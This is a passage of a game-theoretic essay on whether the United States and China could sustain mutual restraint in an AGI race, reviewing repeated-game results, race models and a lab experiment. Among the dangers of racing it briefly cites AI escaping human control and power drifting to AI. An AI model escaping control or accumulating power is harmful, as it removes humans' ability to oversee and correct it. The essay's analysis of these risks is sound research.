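Ray also gives an example in which a harsher threat does help. Two firms earn 10 each if both limit their output and 7 each in the equilibrium of the one-shot game, and a firm that cheats earns 15. The threat of returning to 7 forever deters cheating only if the discount factor is at least 5/8. The firms could instead agree to respond to cheating by flooding the market for one period, losing 15 each, and then resume cooperation. If either firm refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. This works at a discount factor of 3/5, so less patient firms can cooperate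 even though the punishment lasts only one period.

Fudenberg and Maskin restored the full range of outcomes while keeping the threats credible. With two players, every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax level is the average payoff in some subgame-perfect equilibrium, for all discount factors close enough to 1. They proved the same result for three or more players, provided that the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. This means that one player can be made better off without making the others better off to match.

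Fudenberg and Maskin show why the dimension condition is needed with a game in which three players each choose one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but then they get 0 as well, and nobody can reward them for it without rewarding the offender equally. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average of less than ¼, however patient the players are. Rival states' payoffs rarely rise and fall together this closely, so the condition should seldom matter in practice.

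When the condition holds, the proof relies on a plan with three phases:

1. Everyone plays the agreed actions.
2. If one player departs from them, the others hold it to its minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out its gain.
3. Everyone then moves to a new arrangement for good. The offender gets a little less than it did originally, and each punisher gets a small bonus compared with what it would receive if it had been the offender.

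If anyone departs from the plan during the punishment or afterwards, the punishment phase starts again with that player as the target. A player that fails to punish avoids a few periods of lower payoffs but permanently loses its bonus. Suppose that punishing lowers a state's total payoff by 2, and that the bonus is 0.1 in every later period. The bonus outweighs this loss if the discount factor is above roughly 0.95. Two players don't need a bonus. Each holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and they start again if either departs.

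The bonus solved a problem with an earlier proof. In the 1970s Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had proved a subgame-perfect version of the theorem for players who do not discount the future. Their proof used an endless chain of threats, in which players punish anyone who fails to punish. Aumann illustrates this with a speeding driver who offers no bribe for fear that the policeman will report it, while the policeman would refuse one for fear that the driver will report him. The chain can fail when players discount the future. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, each threat must be backed by a longer punishment, but extending an already long punishment adds little deterrence when players give little weight to distant losses.

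### Grim trigger, tit for tat and limited punishment

Grim trigger is the harshest response available in the racing game, but a single breach or false alarm ends restraint forever. It also requires both sides to continue a punishment that both would gain by ending. A limited punishment, in which both states race for a fixed number of periods after a breach and then return to restraint, largely avoids these problems. A state that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each period of the punishment, so a shorter punishment deters cheating only if states are more patient.

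| Periods of mutual racing after a breach | Lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no discounting at all) |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| For ever (grim trigger) | 0.50 |

Most of the deterrent comes from the first few periods of punishment. Two states with a discount factor of 0.65 could respond to a breach with two years of racing and lose nothing by forgiving it afterwards.

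*Tit for tat* is more forgiving still. A state that follows it starts with restraint and then copies its rival's previous move. Its weakness, as Rasmusen explains, is that retaliation may not be worth carrying out. Suppose both states follow tit for tat and A races once. B races in the next period while A, copying B's earlier restraint, holds back. They then continue to take turns racing indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.8, B's payoff from the moment it retaliates is about 11, but it would get 15 if it overlooked the breach and both returned to restraint. Tit for tat is therefore not a subgame-perfect equilibrium here, although it is a Nash equilibrium for both states to follow it if their discount factor is at least one half.

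Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, to which he invited mainly experts in game theory. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, one of the simplest programs, and it won. It won again in the second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), where the 62 entrants could study the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success to never cheating first, retaliating at once, forgiving quickly and behaving in a way that other programs could easily recognise.

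These results depended a good deal on which programs entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, helped by the many entrants who had designed their programs to cooperate with it. A program by Otto Borufsen, which behaved much like tit for tat but could escape alternating retaliation, won 31%. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a larger field of 272 programs, the best of the original entries came sixteenth.

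The tournaments support reciprocity in general more than tit for tat in particular. Two governments that sometimes misread each other would do better with a rule that can end a cycle of retaliation. This matters more the harder it is to observe what a rival is doing.

Keeping a punishment ready can also be a burden. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) reviews a model that Rubinstein published in 1986, in which players care first about their average payoff and then about keeping their strategy simple. They are therefore tempted to drop any punishment they never use, which leaves the rival free to cheat. A government would run the same risk if it let its means of retaliation decay because its rival had behaved well for years.

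### When both sides know the last round

In Axelrod's second tournament, entrants did not know how long a match would last, so they could not write programs that planned to cheat on the final move. When the ending is known, restraint can disappear completely. Suppose both states know that they will play exactly ten times, once a year. In the tenth year, restraint cannot win any future cooperation, so both race, whatever has happened before. In the ninth year, each knows that the other will race in the tenth regardless, so restraint again brings no benefit and both race. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both states race every year, however patient they are.

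Uncertainty about when the game will end helps sustain cooperation only if there is no fixed date by which it must end. If the game has the same small chance of ending every year, a state in year 50 faces the same prospects as it did in year 1. The chance of an ending lowers the discount factor, but no year is known in advance to be the last. If the game must end by a fixed date but may end sooner, the time left shrinks towards zero, and Rasmusen notes that such a game behaves like one with a known end.

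A fixed end does less harm to cooperation if the players can still threaten each other in the final rounds. Benoît and Krishna show that such threats require more than one equilibrium in those rounds, so that players can reward good conduct with one and punish cheating with another. Suppose the two states face the prisoner's dilemma for nine years and the stag hunt in the tenth, when mutual restraint is worth 4 to each and mutual racing 2. They agree that they will both hold back in the tenth year if neither has raced before, and will both race otherwise. A state that races in the ninth year gains 1 at once and loses 2 a year later, so it holds back if its discount factor is at least one half. If any earlier breach leads to racing until the end, the threshold for the earlier years is also one half. A treaty with an expiry date can therefore hold if both sides expect to want a successor and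 would refuse to sign one with a state that had cheated.

Doubt about the rival's character can also sustain restraint for a time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1982 result by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson that in a long but finite prisoner's dilemma, a little uncertainty about payoffs is enough for cooperation in all but the last few rounds. An argument that Fudenberg and Maskin use can help estimate how many remaining periods are enough. Suppose each state thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will follow grim trigger come what may, and neither discounts the future. A state that races now gets at most 4, then 2 in every later period. If it holds back, it risks getting 0 once, but has a 10% chance of getting 3 in every remaining period. Holding back is the better choice as long as at least 38 periods remain, which is 38 years if a period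 is a year, but only about three years if it is a month. Fudenberg and Maskin caution that a theorist can obtain almost any outcome by assuming a different kind of unusual rival.

Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that restricting players to fairly simple strategies can also make cooperation possible, even when they know which round is last.

The absence of a last round doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In an example by Benoît and Krishna, the game never ends, but the discount factor declines towards one half. Whether the players can cooperate depends on how much a player gains by cheating. In the racing game, suppose both states know that in ten years the discount factor will drop below one half and stay there, perhaps because one side will by then be close to winning outright. They will race from that point on, so restraint before then unravels as it would before a known last round.

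### Possible does not mean likely

The folk theorem shows only that restraint is possible. Permanent racing is an equilibrium of the repeated game at every discount factor, because if B races every year whatever A does, A can do no better than race as well. It is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below one half and one of infinitely many when it is above, and the theorem gives no way to choose among them. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that some particular behaviour arises in equilibrium when almost any behaviour can. Ray warns that we have no right to assume that players will reach the best equilibrium. In one of his examples, sellers can get stuck at a price so high that all of them would earn more by lowering it together.

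Two patient states may still fail to cooperate if each doubts that the other will. Suppose each chooses between grim trigger and permanent racing, and the discount factor is 0.8. If both choose grim trigger, each gets a total of 15. If both race, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 8. These payoffs form a stag hunt, in which a state needs to be at least 40% confident that the other will choose grim trigger before it does so itself. For a discount factor *δ*, the required confidence is 2 × (1 − *δ*).

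| Discount factor | Confidence each state needs that the other has chosen grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

Patience thus makes trust easier, but states still need it. At a discount factor of exactly one half, the lowest at which the folk theorem allows restraint, the slightest doubt makes a state race. Signals of peaceful intent, such as those Charles Glaser studied, still help patient rivals settle on the better equilibrium.

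The versions of the theorem described so far also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, which Cold War governments did not. In 1964 Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, began working for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and a year later it started a larger project on the disarmament talks in Geneva. Aumann told Hart that he and Michael Maschler were struck by how the negotiators met again and again, which made a repeated game the natural model. But neither superpower knew how many weapons the other had, and its proposals might reveal something about its own arsenal. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns developed a theory of repeated games with incomplete information in a series of reports between 1966 and 1968.

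The main lesson of repeated games with incomplete information, as Aumann summed it up, is that a player cannot use information in the long run without revealing it. Today, a state that exploits flaws it has secretly found in its rival's software will eventually reveal what it knows, so it has to leave the flaws alone if it wants to keep the secret.

The number of players also matters. In a standard model of price competition described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *n* identical firms can keep prices high only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten, because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks as the number of firms grows, while the gain from undercutting the others does not. If a dozen competing companies had to maintain restraint on AI without help from their governments, they would need to be far more patient than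 two states that could control their own firms.

### Four conditions for lasting restraint

For two states in the position of A and B, the theory comes down to four conditions, all of which must hold on both sides:

1. *Mutual restraint is worth more than punishment.* In the racing game it is worth 3, compared with 2 under mutual racing. If a state would rather race than see both sides hold back, the other conditions make no difference.
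2. *Each side sees cheating in time.* The thresholds above assume that a breach comes to light after one period and that nobody mistakes restraint for racing.
3. *The future weighs enough.* The discount factor must be at least one half with these payoffs, and higher if cheating brings a larger gain or the punishment is short.
4. *Punishment is credible.* The injured state must still be able to punish after the breach, and must prefer doing so to letting the matter drop.

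## Whether both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing

Repetition can make two states keep a bargain only if both want it. The payoff table assumes they do, since each state gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual racing. But a government that expects to win, or that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated, might prefer mutual racing, which would leave the two states in deadlock.

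### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before arguing against it. They define AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A state races to AGI if the wish to build it first drives most of its actions on frontier AI. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's.

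The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals lack it gains a decisive lead.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that lead.
4. At least one rival is racing or is likely to start.

Many supporters of racing accept that AGI could be dangerous but argue that researchers learn to make AI safe mainly by studying and using more capable models, so slowing down would delay progress on safety as well as the danger.

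Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the case for racing into a table with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma used here (4, 3, 2 and 0), then revise it in three steps.

| Outcome for the state | The case for racing | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about a decisive lead | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
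| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. AI might escape human control, its owners might use it to dominate everyone else, or a state that expected to be dominated might start a war to prevent it. Rapid change might also bring one disruption after another until societies could not recover, and competition might lead people to hand power to AI little by little. Learning to make AI do what its developers intend would remove only the danger of losing control. The other dangers call for laws and treaties, which take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see safety research as a reason not to race, because if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

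The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the leader might not get a decisive lead, for instance if its rival steals its models. The payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because the two states could share safety research and would be less likely to go to war. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each state does best to show restraint if the other does too.

Most of the change comes from the final step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Without it, a state gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. With it, a state needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but in a stag hunt the size of the numbers determines how much trust the players need. The increase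 also assumes that cooperation will work well, which is part of what their opponents deny.

### How much danger it takes

A version that adds nothing for cooperation is a harder test. Suppose that any racing, by one state or both, ruins both with probability 0.3, and that ruin is worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, and mutual racing 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, so the game is a stag hunt. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state does better to restrain itself when

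3*p* ≥ 2.8*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*)

Both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, but each will race unless it is at least 87.5% sure that the other will show restraint.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the probability of ruin passes 25%, because racing alone is then worth less than the 3 each state gets from mutual restraint. A lower probability still makes restraint easier to sustain if the game repeats. At 20%, racing alone is worth 3.2 and mutual racing 1.6. The lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains restraint is then 0.125, down from 0.5 with no risk of ruin, even if the states lose only one period's payoff when ruin occurs.

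The confidence required is so high because a state cannot escape the danger by holding back alone. If its rival races anyway, the state faces the same risk of ruin and also falls behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

Whether a state prefers restraint depends largely on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose ruin is worth −10, losing the race is worth 0, and a race between two states that avoids ruin is worth 2 to each on average. If one racer creates a 30% chance of ruin, a state that holds back while its rival races can expect −3. If joining the race leaves the danger at 30%, the state can expect −1.6, so it joins. If a second racer raises the danger to 50%, because each cuts corners to keep up with the other,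 joining yields −4, and the state does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A puts the chance of ruin at 30% and B puts it at zero, A is in a stag hunt and B in a prisoner's dilemma. A then has little reason to expect restraint from B unless the game repeats, so one sceptical government can be enough to start a race.

### Racing and pacing as safety research advances

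So far this section has treated the danger as fixed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two competing firms and lets the danger depend on how far AI is ahead of safety research.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The *safety threshold* represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The *hazard*, the rate at which disasters arrive, rises or stays the same as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety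 research catches up.

A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms can race at speed 1, or they can *pace* themselves by following the threshold at speed *g*, and pacing carries no risk.

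If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), a gain they must weigh against the hazard. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up a larger amount of growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. Because the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much. The possible outcomes depend on how the effective hazard compares with the two cutoffs.

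| Effective hazard | What the firms do | Closest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Both firms would rather race together than pace together. | Deadlock |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing. | Stag hunt |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. | A game in which restraint can pay without trust |

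An example shows why firms can get stuck racing in the middle range. Let *α* be 2, *β* be 1 and *g* be one half, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and let the effective hazard be 0.9. One firm is at the safety threshold and the other is slightly behind. If the leader slows until the follower catches up, and the follower then keeps racing, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 for each unit of its present profit rate. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although two firms level at the threshold would each get 0.4 by pacing and only about 0.345 by racing.

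Under the same formulas, slowing down would be worth about 0.37 to the leader if the follower would start pacing once it caught up. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower would do so. This threshold is much lower than 87.5%, mainly because the leader risks little by slowing down, since it can see what the follower does and start racing again at once.

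Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the smaller reward for racing. Patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

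Delay has the opposite effect. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms keep racing even under the strategy meant to sustain pacing, because a pause would be long and they would be exposed to disaster for much of it. Two rivals might therefore prefer mutual restraint this year but not in three years, even though the danger will have grown.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms and suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. Their firms lose only profits in a disaster, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives would find pacing more attractive. But the firms in the main model see each other's progress immediately, and pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they are developing. Nobody has measured the effective hazard or the speed of safety research, so the model cannot show which range the two countries are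 in.

### Hostility and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how dislike of a rival affects the risks that developers accept. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, from none to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

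A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table below applies the model's formulas to cases where differences in capability can be as large as differences in precautions.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
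|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

*Chance of disaster*

Halving the enmity lowers the danger in every case, and adding competitors raises it. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities also cut corners when enmity is high, but a team cuts more if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

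Hostility has a similar effect in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where states decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up. Its restraint is less secure when the two are bitter enemies.

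These races have no option to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds one. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence. Each can either race, with a 15% chance that its system escapes control if it wins, or pause to make development as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, and the main variable is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale.

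Suppose two states are level in the race, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well what building the technology requires. According to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. A mutual pause is stable at or above that ratio, but pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 8.86. Between these figures the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust".

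The results are less hopeful when one state is ahead. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning an equal contest, it is willing to join a mutual pause whatever the cost of losing control. The state behind is willing only if that cost is at least 3.56, because racing is its best chance of overtaking a careful leader. When the cost is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses even though its rival races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the model is right, China would be harder to persuade to pause than the United States.

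But the model can't be used to test whether the states want mutual restraint, because its assumptions guarantee that they do. In the model, a joint pause removes the danger and leaves each state's chance of eventually winning unchanged, so both always prefer it to a joint race. A real pause might last for years, delay the benefits of AI, or let the state behind catch up. The 15% risk is also a rough figure, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys in which AI researchers gave widely varying answers.

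They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. A 2025 poll found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The evidence from governments ends just before American policy shifted away from safety. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

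### What people did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing volunteers online, with each playing a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they were tied.

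Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out all their earnings if they won or tied. The risk for a player who always chose unsafe development was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players who disliked risk would play more safely. The results supported neither prediction. Players made unsafe choices somewhat less often at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but they made many in every group.

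The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

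If only the payoffs from each round counted, the game would be a deadlock, because two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. The prize and the setbacks change this at the higher risks. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safety would earn about 59 each. Two who never did could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Players in the two higher-risk groups would therefore have done far better under mutual restraint, yet they still often raced. This is some evidence that a shared interest in restraint is not enough to produce it. It is poor evidence about governments, which have more at stake and more time to think. The game also differs from AI competition in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

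### Relative gains

A state may also judge an outcome by how well its rival does, which scholars of international relations call a concern with *relative gains*. The payoff table can include this concern if we subtract a fraction *k* of the rival's payoff from the state's own. The payoff is then 3 − 3*k* for mutual restraint and 2 − 2*k* for mutual racing. Mutual restraint remains better as long as *k* is below 1, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only if a state cares about its rival's losses as much as its own gains.

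Restraint becomes harder to sustain well before that. Racing alone is still worth 4, because the rival gets nothing, but mutual restraint is worth less than before. The lowest discount factor that sustains restraint under grim trigger rises from 0.5 to (1 + 3*k*) / (2 + 2*k*), which is about 0.67 if *k* is 0.2 and 0.83 if *k* is 0.5.

A higher *k* undermines unequal bargains most. Under the arrangement that gives A an average of 3.25 and B 2.25, B prefers the race once its *k* is above 0.2. Any bargain between the United States and China is likely to be unequal, because they start from different positions. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and an equal limit on compute would remove it.

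In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a concern with relative gains is more likely to make restraint between equals fragile than to make it unwanted. As *β* approaches *α*, a firm's profit comes to depend only on its lead over its rival. Two firms that advance together then gain almost nothing, so the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), approaches zero, and the deadlock range shrinks with it. The upper cutoff does not change, so both firms may still race for fear of falling behind.

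### What American and Chinese leaders seem to want

The clearest statements in favour of mutual restraint come from the AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

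These companies have kept releasing models. Their leaders may still be sincere, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma or a distrustful stag hunt would do the same. But an appeal is easy to make, and the leading companies might profit from a slowdown. The investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

Support for pacing may also depend on who is ahead. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe, and he favoured controls on chip exports to China (summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*). He could hold that position and still support restraint among American companies, or a pause that keeps China behind. It does not show whether he would prefer equal restraint with China to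 a race that the United States was winning.

The American government's official aim has been to win the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In January 2026 the Department of War claimed that "speed wins". But the 2026 National Defense Strategy said that peace was possible on terms that favoured Americans and that China could also accept, and by September the risks of AI were high on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi. The administration may be changing its view of the danger, or it may only be willing to discuss the danger.

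Beijing presents itself as the side that wants cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for the global governance of AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that year that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed that it was racing to AGI. Beijing's slowness to admit the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with racing as fast as possible, although it would be consistent with a longer-term effort to compete using Chinese chips. Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues.

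Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China does not want restraint. They say it seeks to replace the existing world order and is preparing to invade Taiwan, with AI as a means to both. They think Beijing favours arms control because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ignored it, and because China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They expect China to join an agreement only if doing so gives it a comparative advantage. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents.

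Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat, that would not put it in deadlock, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma also most prefers to race while its rival holds back. China would be in deadlock only if it preferred mutual racing to an agreement that it could not break without being caught. Their essay offers little evidence of this preference beyond the claim that Beijing's political aims are incompatible with America's. Their account of China's weakness even suggests the opposite, because a state that is behind in models and chips has less to gain from an open race.

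Their advice to Washington is closer to deadlock. They want the United States to deny technology to its adversaries and go "as quickly as possible", because they see no other way for it to stay superior. An American government that agreed with them would turn down mutual restraint even if China were certain to comply.

A small change to the table shows when such a view makes sense. Suppose mutual racing produces one clear winner, who gets 4, and a loser, who gets 0, instead of leaving the states level. A state that thinks it has a probability *w* of winning can expect 4*w* from the race, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint if *w* is above 75%. If the state also sees a 10% chance that the race will ruin both sides, it has to be more than 83% confident of winning for racing to be the better choice. If that chance is 25% or higher, no level of confidence makes racing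 better than mutual restraint.

On these terms, Washington is more likely than Beijing to be in deadlock. The United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of several months, so an official who doubts the danger could reasonably put the chance of winning above 75%. A Chinese official who accepted the same odds would expect a payoff of at most 1 from racing and should want a fair agreement, though perhaps not one that kept China permanently behind. Both governments could also be overconfident. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, both would refuse to stop, even though their actual chances can't add up to more than 100%.

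The evidence on motives is too limited to show that both governments prefer mutual restraint, but it suggests what would change their minds. An incident or experiment that convinced American officials that racing carried a substantial risk of catastrophe would matter more than any Chinese promise, because it would make racing less attractive even though they expect to win. China would need some assurance that stopping would not leave it permanently in second place.

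The leader could also offer something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can be self-enforcing, since the leader can stop sharing if the other state resumes work. When being first is very valuable, however, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Washington could offer access to chips, since it already decides which American chips China may buy. But chips would also help China catch up, so the offer could close the gap that the bargain depends on.

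## Whether cheating would be detected in time

A promise of restraint is worth little if the other side can break it without anyone finding out. The thresholds so far assume that cheating is detected promptly and accurately. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because companies do much of the work in private, on computers that also do other things.

### Late discovery

Suppose A starts to race while B holds back, and B finds out only after *k* periods. A gets 4 in each of those periods and 2 in every later one, instead of the steady 3 it would get from restraint. Averaged over the whole game, restraint is at least as good for A when

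3 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + 2*δ*ᵏ

This simplifies to *δ*ᵏ ≥ ½, so the discount factor must be at least 0.5 if B finds out after one period, 0.84 after four and 0.94 after twelve.

The term *δ*ᵏ is the weight that A gives today to a payoff it will receive when B finds out. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.86, as in the earlier example, would therefore hold back even if it could race in secret for four years. Four years seems too long for AI, because the table assumes that a secret racer gains 1 every year and that its rival can punish it as effectively in the fifth year as in the first. If a secret lead keeps growing, much shorter delays can destroy an agreement.

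### False alarms

Monitoring can also fail by reporting a breach that never happened. Suppose that at the end of each period both states learn whether an alarm has sounded. It sounds with probability *d* if one of them has raced and with probability *e* if both have held back. Under grim trigger, both race for ever after the first alarm.

Let *V* be what the agreement is worth to an honest state, compared with racing for ever. The state gains 1 this period, because it gets 3 instead of 2, and the agreement survives into the next period with probability 1 − *e*. So

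*V* = 1 + *δ*(1 − *e*)*V*, which gives *V* = 1 / (1 − *δ*(1 − *e*))

Cheating once brings an extra 1 now but raises the chance of losing the agreement from *e* to *d*. The state holds back if *δ*(*d* − *e*)*V* ≥ 1. Substituting for *V* gives

*δ* ≥ 1 / (1 + *d* − 2*e*)

An alarm that never errs (*d* = 1 and *e* = 0) gives the familiar threshold of one half. If *d* is no more than twice *e*, no amount of patience is enough. The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when an honest state can expect the agreement to last 1/*e* periods, each worth 1 to it. Cheating gains the state 1 immediately but adds *d* − *e* to the chance of losing all those periods, so it stops being profitable only when (*d* − *e*)/*e* reaches 1, that is, when *d* reaches 2*e*.

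| | Chance of an alarm if someone cheats | Chance of an alarm if nobody does | Lowest discount factor | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring | 90% | 5% | 0.56 | 20 periods |
| Poor monitoring | 50% | 20% | 0.91 | 5 periods |
| Two poor systems, when both must sound | 25% | 4% | 0.85 | 25 periods |

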